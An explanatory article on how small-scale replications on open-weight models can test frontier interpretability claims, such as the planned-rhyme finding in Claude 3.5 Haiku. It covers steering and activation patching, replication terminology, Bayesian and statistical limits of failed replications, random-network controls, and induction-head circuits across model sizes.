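# What small-scale replications can verify about frontier interpretability claims

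## Frontier interpretability claims and why outsiders test them on other models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Several of the field's best-known findings concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Usually only the developer can look inside those models, so researchers elsewhere test the findings on open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and alter.

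One such finding is about how a model chooses rhymes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight commercial model of their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. When they steered the model toward a different word at the line break, it ended its line with that word in 70% of a random sample of 25 poems.

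Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment, because it requires the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that define it, and Anthropic has not released them. Customers of a closed model send text and get text back. Some companies also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model thought each candidate word was, but the Claude models do not, according to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can no longer get even text from Claude 3.5 Haiku on the platforms that Anthropic operates, where requests to retired models fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the model as retired on February 19, 2026.

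The experiment also requires a dictionary that translates the model's internal numbers into concepts. Anthropic's dictionary, a trained network with 30 million entries, is also private. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) published guidance for building such a dictionary in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, along with the code for their viewing interface. They estimated that building one for Google's open Gemma 2 models would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for the version with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for the one with 9 billion. This helps outsiders study Gemma but not Haiku, because the dictionary learns from the model's internal numbers and only Anthropic can record Haiku's.

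In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on open models and found that the original paper also does not report the strength of the intervention or the probability of the new word without it.

Outsiders have good reasons to check frontier interpretability claims. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are success cases, and that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a reproducibility challenge in 2026. Its call for papers cites evidence that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability itself needs auditing before anyone relies on it in safety work or governance.

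### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and it produces one new token at a time. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. In the notation of Chlenski and colleagues, slightly simplified, the stream after the last layer L is a plain sum:

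h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h₀ is the token's starting list, and a and m are the contributions of the two halves of each layer. The attention half produces a by bringing in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) half produces m by processing each token position separately with units called neurons.

An invented model, small enough to work out by hand, can illustrate the terms. It has a residual stream of two numbers, two layers with one neuron each, no attention, and a vocabulary of two words. After the second layer, the first number is the score for "green" and the second is the score for "rabbit". The model outputs the word with the higher score.

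Suppose the input is (2, 1). The neuron in layer 1 reads the second number, so its value is 1. It adds three times that value to the second number, so the stream becomes (2, 4). The neuron in layer 2 subtracts the first number from the second and counts any negative result as zero, so its value is 4 − 2 = 2. It subtracts half that value from the first number and adds the full value to the second. The stream ends at (1, 6), and the model outputs "rabbit".

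The weights are the multipliers in this calculation, such as the 3 and the 0.5, that stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that depend on the input, namely the neurons' values of 1 and 2 and the stream at each stage. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation for any input, which is why access to them matters so much.

The neuron in layer 2 responds to how far "rabbit" is ahead of "green", not to either number alone. This difference corresponds to the direction (−1, 1) in the stream. A direction that stands for one concept is called a feature. In the toy model, one neuron matches one feature exactly, which is unrealistic. Ameisen and colleagues write that a neuron in a real model often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, partly because models have to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks,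 such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to express the activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic's 30-million-entry dictionary for Haiku is a cross-layer transcoder, a type of transcoder whose features can write to several later layers.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a task together. The two neurons in the toy model form one. If layer 1 had not raised the second number to 4, the stream would have stayed at (2, 1), and the neuron in layer 2 would not have responded. Ameisen and colleagues write that the term originally had a strict definition, in which the parts are directions in activation space and the connections are the weights between them, but that many papers now use it for almost any connected subset of a network.

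### Steering and activation patching

A feature that is active whenever a model is going to write "rabbit" may cause that output or only coincide with it. To find out which, researchers change the model's activations while it runs, usually with one of two operations, and observe how the output changes.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream:

h' = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the push and the number α its strength. In the toy model, let v be (1, −1), which pushes the output from "rabbit" towards "green", and apply it after layer 1, where h is (2, 4). With α = 0.5, the stream becomes (2.5, 3.5) and the model still outputs "rabbit". With α = 2, it becomes (4, 2), the neuron in layer 2 falls to zero, and the model outputs "green". The output changes once α passes 1. A second researcher who knew the direction but not the strength, and tried 0.5, would report that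 steering does not work. This matters in practice because the most effective strength ranged from 1 to 25 across the combinations of model and transcoder that Jacopin tested.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a donor input, saves some activations, and inserts them into a run on a recipient input. Suppose the donor starts as (2, 0), which leaves both neurons at zero, and the model outputs "green". The recipient is the original input, (2, 1). Replacing one neuron's value in the recipient's run with the donor's value shows how much that neuron matters to the choice of word.

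| Run | Stream after layer 1 | Layer 2 neuron | Final scores (green, rabbit) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (2, 4) | 2 | (1, 6) | rabbit |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | (2.5, 3.5) | 1 | (2, 4.5) | rabbit |
| Steering, α = 2 | (4, 2) | 0 | (4, 2) | green |
| Patch layer 1 neuron, 1 → 0 | (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | green |
| Patch layer 2 neuron, 2 → 0 | (2, 4) | 0 | (2, 4) | rabbit |

Patching the neuron in layer 1 changes the output word, while patching the one in layer 2 only cuts the lead of "rabbit" from 5 points to 2. So the choice of word depends on the layer 1 neuron, although both neurons belong to the circuit and both push the output toward "rabbit".

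Patching is practical for outsiders because it inserts values the model produced itself, so it needs no feature dictionary and no choice of strength. Its weakness is that a patch carries over everything that differs between the two inputs at that spot. Jacopin addressed this by using pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, so whatever the patch transferred at the following line break could only come from that word.

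Both operations require writing new numbers into a running model. A service that only accepts and returns text does not allow this, so an outsider with an Anthropic account cannot perform either one to test a claim about Haiku's internals.

### Reproduction, replication and generality

The sciences have never agreed on what to call rechecking a result. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that what one field calls "reproducibility" another calls "replicability". *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) records that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, adopted definitions of the two terms and later swapped them.

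The most helpful definitions for interpretability are the ones closest to the National Academies'. A reproduction repeats a study with the same model, data and code. A replication tests the same claim with a new model, new data or a new implementation. A test of generality checks whether a claim holds beyond the cases it was originally made for.

Standard schemes for classifying replications were not designed for interpretability. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by the organisers of the reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sorts studies by whether the data change, the analysis changes, or both. In interpretability the model is the object of study, and an outsider usually has to change that too. Whether the result still counts as a replication depends on what the original claim was about. A study of Gemma can replicate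 the claim that a certain technique finds meaningful features in language models, but it can only test whether the finding that Haiku plans its rhymes is general. Jacopin calls *Planning or Improvisation?* a stress test and not a faithful reproduction, since the models, the transcoders and the way of finding features all differ from the original.

One also cannot assume that models which behave alike work alike. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to another's accounts for. The median r² over pairs of models was 0.72 for the models' leanings towards yes or no, but 0.45 for the effect of deleting individual sentences from the prompt, which indicates what the answer rested on.

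Open weights make a true reproduction possible for a study of a finished model's internals, provided the study's data and code are also available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds open weights sufficient for many interpretability questions but not all, because researchers studying how training data shaped a mechanism often also need that data or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also acknowledges that nobody can rerun training from the weights alone.

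### Small models and small budgets

A "small-scale" replication can mean one with a small model or one with a small budget, and the two are easy to confuse because they often go together. Jacopin's study is small in both senses. Its models have 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, which Jacopin estimates is a hundredth to a thousandth of Haiku's size, and they ran on one consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

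Researchers on a low budget can still study large models. Chlenski and colleagues lacked the computing power to run Llama models with 70 billion parameters, so they used copies run by a hosting service. Researchers can even test claims about closed models if the claims concern only the models' output. An earlier study had given the printed weights of neural networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it in plain language what the networks were. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeated all eight of that study's tests with another frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, in 193 runs that cost $83.38. This was possible because the models' answers were the only evidence. To steer or patch a large model on a small budget, a researcher needs open weights and either hardware that can hold them or a host that gives access to the activations.

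A small model may lack the ability being studied. Jacopin's model, for example, did not rhyme at all on bare prompts, and reached a rhyme rate of 78% only after several lines of verse had set the pattern. Using a large model on a small budget avoids that problem but allows fewer prompts and fewer repeats, so a real but modest effect can go unnoticed.

### Four kinds of claim

Papers on model internals make claims of quite different scope, often within a few paragraphs of each other.

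A method claim is a claim that a technique works. For example, Anthropic reported in 2024, in a paper listed in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that a sparse autoencoder can extract many interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

An existence claim is a claim that a mechanism occurs in at least one model. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies, including the planned rhyme, "existence proofs".

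A commonality claim is that many models share a mechanism. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic explored the hypothesis that language models learn from examples in the prompt mainly through induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

A single-model claim attributes a property to one named model. For example, Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares features across languages more than a smaller model does.

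One experiment can bear on all four kinds of claim, and readers easily confuse them. The rhyme study is evidence that Anthropic's tracing method finds real mechanisms, that some language model plans, and that Haiku in particular does. "Language models plan ahead" is a claim about how common planning is, which a study of a single model cannot support. Follow-up work has tested different claims. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, several groups rebuilt the tracing method for open models and reproduced many of the original findings, which is good evidence for the method but almost none about Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) introduces much simpler tests of planning and applies them to 23 models, which provides evidence about how common planning is.

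Claims that models share a mechanism are also ambiguous about whether the models share only its function or also its location. Two copies of one architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can do the same job in different places. *Position* (2026) cites work in which the layers most responsible for telling apart the senses of a word varied with the random seed. Anyone making such a claim has to specify which kind of sharing they mean, because a replication that looks only in the original's layer may find nothing there even if the mechanism is two layers up.

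## What success or failure in another model implies

If a researcher looks for a frontier model's mechanism in a small open model and does not find it, the original claim may be wrong. It may also be right, if the small model performs the task in another way or the test missed the mechanism. A positive result can mislead too, because some tests give positive results on almost anything. To interpret either outcome, the researcher needs a definition of "the same mechanism" and some idea of how likely the two models are to share it.

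### When two models have the same mechanism

The attention half of each layer consists of several parallel heads. In a blog post, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines a study that finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model attach adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained the model from a different random start, they would have no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this again, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The researcher therefore has to say which part of the finding can carry over to another model, since a claim about those two heads cannot.

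*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence", modelled on the ways neuroscientists compare cells across brains.

| Axis | What the two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job | Removing the heads that attach "quick" and "brown" to "fox" causes similar errors in both models |
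| Developmental | The parts appear at a similar point in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens in both models |
| Positional | The parts are in a similar place | The heads are halfway through the stack of layers in both models |
| Relational | The parts connect to other parts in the same way | The heads come right after a layer of heads with another known job in both models |
| Configurational | The parts have a similar geometry | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights in both models |

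Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, but agreement on the other four makes it more credible that two circuits are the same. Induction heads do well on four of the five axes, and Trott knew of no research on the configurational axis.

Trott then tried two of the axes on the 1-back head, one of the simplest mechanisms in a language model, which attends from each token to the one before it. The models came from Pythia, an open model family whose developers also released copies trained from different random seeds and checkpoints saved during training. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ran all 36 models on a laptop. At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott gave every model sentences from ten English stories and calculated the average share of attention that each head gave to the preceding token.

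In all four sizes, 1-back attention emerged at nearly the same time, around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their strongest heads scored higher.

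The positions matched much less well. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, since any two curves that start flat and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and did not remove any to see what changed, so the study did not test the functional axis. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if findings generalise at all, they should do so between near-identical models trained on the same data.

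Even "doing the same job" is ambiguous, as a dispute about very small networks illustrates. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, so that sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks arranged the numbers as points on a circle. The researchers reported that networks with ordinary attention add the two angles (the "Clock" algorithm), while networks with constant attention average the two points and work out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in (the "Pizza" algorithm). When they isolated one circle in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula for 75%.

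For *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of the same trained networks and studied whole groups of neurons together. They found nearly identical geometry in both and concluded that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. Earlier that year, largely the same team had described both kinds as versions of one abstract procedure in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). They compared the procedure to a search algorithm that programmers can implement in several ways. Whether a Pizza network replicates a finding about a Clock network thus depends on the level of description. A researcher who chooses the level only after seeing the results can interpret almost any failed replication as a success.

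Lists of components are an especially poor basis for comparing circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports three independent runs of an automated circuit search on each of three Pythia models, with five kinds of input. Between 87% and 89% of the connections specific to one kind of input turned up in only one of the three runs, while 60% to 82% of those common to all five kinds turned up in all three. Much of the difference between two published circuits may therefore be noise from the search.

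### How much one result should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after a test. Every number in this example is an assumption, chosen to illustrate the calculation and not taken from any study:

- The probability that the frontier claim is true, before the test, is 0.70.
- If the claim is true, the chance that the small model shares the mechanism is 0.30.
- If the small model has the mechanism, the test detects it 80% of the time.
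- If the small model lacks the mechanism, the test still reports it 5% of the time.
- If the claim is false, the small model lacks the mechanism.

If the claim is true, a success can come from a correct detection or from a false positive, so its probability is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.275. If the claim is false, only a false positive can produce a success, and its probability is 0.05. The probabilities of failure are the remainders, 0.725 and 0.95. Bayes' rule then gives:

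P(true | success) = (0.70 × 0.275) / (0.70 × 0.275 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93

P(true | failure) = (0.70 × 0.725) / (0.70 × 0.725 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.64

A successful replication is strong evidence for the claim, because success is 5.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A failed replication lowers the estimate by only six percentage points. Failure is likely whether or not the claim is true, because under these assumptions most small models lack the mechanism even when the frontier model has it.

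A claim that a method works on language models in general should also hold for a small one, so the sharing chance is close to 1. If it is exactly 1 and everything else is unchanged, a failed replication lowers the estimate from 0.70 to about 0.33. This is an idealisation, since a method may work only on models above a certain size, but it shows why a failed replication counts against a method claim far more than against a claim about one model.

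| Assumptions | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Sharing chance of 1 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| False positive rate of 30% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Small model has the mechanism with chance 0.30 even if the claim is false | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last two rows, a success is weaker evidence for the frontier claim. With a false positive rate of 30%, it raises the estimate only to 0.78. If the small model is just as likely to have the mechanism when the frontier claim is false, neither success nor failure changes the estimate. This may be the case for claims about a single model. A small open model might plan its rhymes whether or not Claude 3.5 Haiku does, so finding planning in the small model would establish only that some language model plans.

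Repeated failures add up only if they are independent. Under the original assumptions, five failures in five models lower the estimate to 0.38 if each model has a separate 0.30 chance of sharing the mechanism. The estimate falls only to 0.62 if the models either all share the mechanism or all lack it, for instance because they are all too small, so testing five such models is hardly better than testing one.

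Some evidence suggests that two models are more likely to share a mechanism if they belong to the same family. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces congruity, a score from 0 to 1 for whether two models solve a task in the same way. Sun and Toneva alter the parts of each model that do not matter for the task, which produces variants that should all work alike. They then check whether the other model's activations resemble the variants' activations as closely as the original model's do. They tested the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task that requires naming the right person at the end of a sentence. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. This suggests that a small relative of the frontier model is a much better test case than an unrelated model of the same size.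 However, the evidence covers only one task and models of up to 2.9 billion parameters, and outsiders can use such a relative only if the developer has released one.

### How many trials a failure needs

The 80% detection rate in the example is the test's statistical power, the chance that it detects a real effect. Small-budget studies often have less power. If the power is only 40%, a failure lowers the estimate for the method claim to 0.60 instead of 0.33.

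For a test that looks for an event and never sees it, the rule of three gives a quick idea of what the test could have missed. Suppose a researcher steers a model n times and the output never changes in the predicted way. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

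(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 25 trials without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 12%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success. If steering works on 2% of prompts, 25 trials have only a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and it takes 80 trials to raise that chance to 80%.

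The bound applies only to what the researcher sampled. Testing a thousand prompts on one model can tightly bound how often an effect occurs in that model, but the sample still contains only one model. If a researcher tested nine seeds of a model, as Trott did at each size, and found a mechanism in none of them, more than a quarter of all retrained copies could still have it.

The rule also applies to false positives. To support the 5% rate in the example, a researcher would need about 60 control runs with no false positives.

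Running more trials does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails to explain the same model's behaviour on another version, so a replication with slightly different prompts can fail even in the original model. Removing part of a model can also give misleading results. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later parts of a model can partly compensate for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. A head may therefore seem unimportant in the second model only because that model compensates better for its removal.

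### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, since several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

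They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should report how uncertain it is and test it against an explicit alternative, such as the hypothesis that a random network would have given an equally good result. To do this, they apply the same method to B randomised versions of the network and count the number k that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is:

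p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the original. Some controls need only one run of the model, so this is feasible even on a small budget.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, which many researchers would take as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But the test could not distinguish them, at any layer, from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes classified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

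The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the input words and survives a pass through random layers. The relevant quantity is therefore how much the trained model adds. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, the last layers of Pythia-160M clearly beat the random ones, so the control can confirm a finding as well as undermine it.

Untrained networks are a weak control for some claims. An untrained model does not write rhymes, so a test of planned rhyme would rarely succeed on one by chance. A stricter control for a steering experiment is to steer the trained model with random vectors of the same strength. Méloux and colleagues accept that different controls suit different questions, and they ask researchers to report which one they chose.

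They think the underlying problem is that the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. In their example, two internal parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either one leaves the output correct. One team could therefore report A as the circuit and another could report B, and each circuit would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit would not help to choose between them, because they are the same size. But when the input is 0, setting either part alone to 1 changes the output, which shows that both belong in the explanation. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

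Two teams in this position would disagree only because each described its circuit as *the* mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) trace many failures to generalise to wording of this kind in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, which cites the Dead Salmons paper. They distinguish three levels of claim: that an activation correlates with a behaviour, that changing it changes the behaviour, and that changing it would have altered the outcome in one particular case. Patching supports the second level for the prompts tested, but it does not rule out other routes to the same behaviour. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That result depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of these may just be conventions of the field.

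Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work there but fail elsewhere. Méloux and colleagues sympathise with the practical approach but note that a benchmark without a control can also produce spurious findings. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Hu and colleagues (November 2026) consider proposals such as Joshi's too local and want a general procedure for inferring mechanisms from experimental results. They propose, among other things, to keep checking which level of description stays stable across models, because an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change.

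## Attention-head circuits across model sizes

Research on attention heads is the longest-running test of whether an algorithm persists when its components change. It began in 2021 with toy models of one or two layers and has since extended to models with 70 billion parameters.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley told Mrs", and treat each word as one token. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. It compares the query with the keys, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head brings to the current position. The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers:

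1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head (Trott's 1-back head) copies information about each token to the position after it. The stream at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Mrs" that matches positions preceded by "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" fits.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position, which raises its score as the next word.

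The induction rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence the model has never seen. Anthropic researchers found the induction circuit in two-layer models with attention but no MLPs, which were simple enough to read the mechanism from the weights. One-layer models had no induction heads, as one would expect, since the second head in the circuit needs the output of the first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. The paper defines in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measures it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the 50th. The study covered 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

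"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents much stronger evidence for small models than for large ones that induction heads drive in-context learning. In small attention-only models, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them also reduced it in small models with MLPs, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence of how much the heads contribute, because attention and MLP layers interact. They did no removal experiments on their full-scale models.

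"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies mainly on timing to link induction heads to in-context learning in larger models. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same early window of training in which in-context learning jumped, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models' advantage in predicting later tokens in a context over earlier ones rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, and then stayed there. The paper also describes heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that both copied random sequences and did more abstract tasks. One of them attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence.

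A common cause could explain the timing. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn in this window to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They called their evidence for this hypothesis "preliminary and indirect".

### Two measures of in-context learning

Later studies confirmed that induction heads are common but narrowed the claim about what they do. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 language models and tested few-shot learning, the ability to perform a task from a few examples in the prompt. Few-shot learning depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose activations encode which task the examples illustrate. The pattern was clearest in larger models, so a researcher extrapolating from small ones would have overestimated the role of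 induction heads.

The two papers measured in-context learning differently. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for the same three models. In each model, removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot learning, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the advantage at later tokens. The 2022 hypothesis is therefore better supported under its own definition of in-context learning than under the few-shot definition, which Olsson and colleagues acknowledged was more popular.

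Induction heads may still contribute indirectly to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and they speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Other work has examined how the circuit forms. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on a synthetic task developed several induction heads with additive effects, and that these heads had many-to-many connections to previous-token heads. Experiments that remove a single head can therefore understate the mechanism's importance. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In the paper's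 experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

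- Indirect object identification: after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary".
- Gendered pronouns: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he".
- Greater-than: given a war that began in 1732, it should complete the end date with a later year. Earlier researchers had traced this circuit in GPT-2.
- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are".

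At each checkpoint, an automated search looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Models of different sizes tended to learn a task after a similar number of tokens, and the relevant types of attention head appeared at about the same time as the ability to do the task.

Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, weakened late in training just as a head in another layer took over this function. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

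Tigges and colleagues examined indirect object identification to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. In the trained 160-million-parameter model, induction heads detect the repeated name, and a second group of heads uses this information to direct the name-mover heads away from it. The name-mover heads then copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one. For each step, the researchers measured the share of the relevant effect that came from the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed stable through training and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the larger models used an additional type of head to detect the repetition.

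Circuits tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size ranged from 0.6 for the gendered-pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task. With so few model sizes, the 0.6 correlation could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the heads that implement it change, but it comes from one task and one model family. Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia gives reason to expect less agreement between families, and Tigges and colleagues found one difference. Copy-suppression heads made the correct name less likely in the original GPT-2 circuit but more likely in Pythia.

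*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports similar roles in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models when a cue in the prompt changes the answer to a multiple-choice question. "Reader" heads attended to the letter that the cue favoured, and "writer" heads passed its influence on to the answer. The heads were in different places in each family, and the circuit was much more spread out in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The writers also passed on the effects of other heads, so the roles recurred more clearly across models than any exact set of connections between heads.

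### Architecture as a rival explanation for size

Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on indirect object identification, induction on random repeated sequences, and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to do 80% damage to performance on each task. The factual-recall column in this table covers only facts that all three models in a family knew. The second column gives the number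 of separate sets of keys and values in the whole model, calculated from the published layer and head counts.

| Model | Sets of keys and values | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
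| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts circuit concentration better than parameter count does. If this is right, comparisons across model families can easily mislead. Within each family, the number of heads in the induction circuit rises or stays the same as models grow, excluding Pythia-160M, which could not do the task. But the number falls from 22 in Pythia-1.4B to 6 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a researcher who compared only those two models might conclude that circuits become more concentrated with size.

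The abrupt change in factual recall occurred within Qwen2.5. Removing the attention heads in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 97.2% in the 1.5-billion model and 92.8% in the 7-billion model. In the smallest model, the most important head was in a later layer. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but with three models the evidence is a single difference between two neighbouring sizes. For the smallest model, the paper's text gives eight removals for 80% damage, but its results table gives one.

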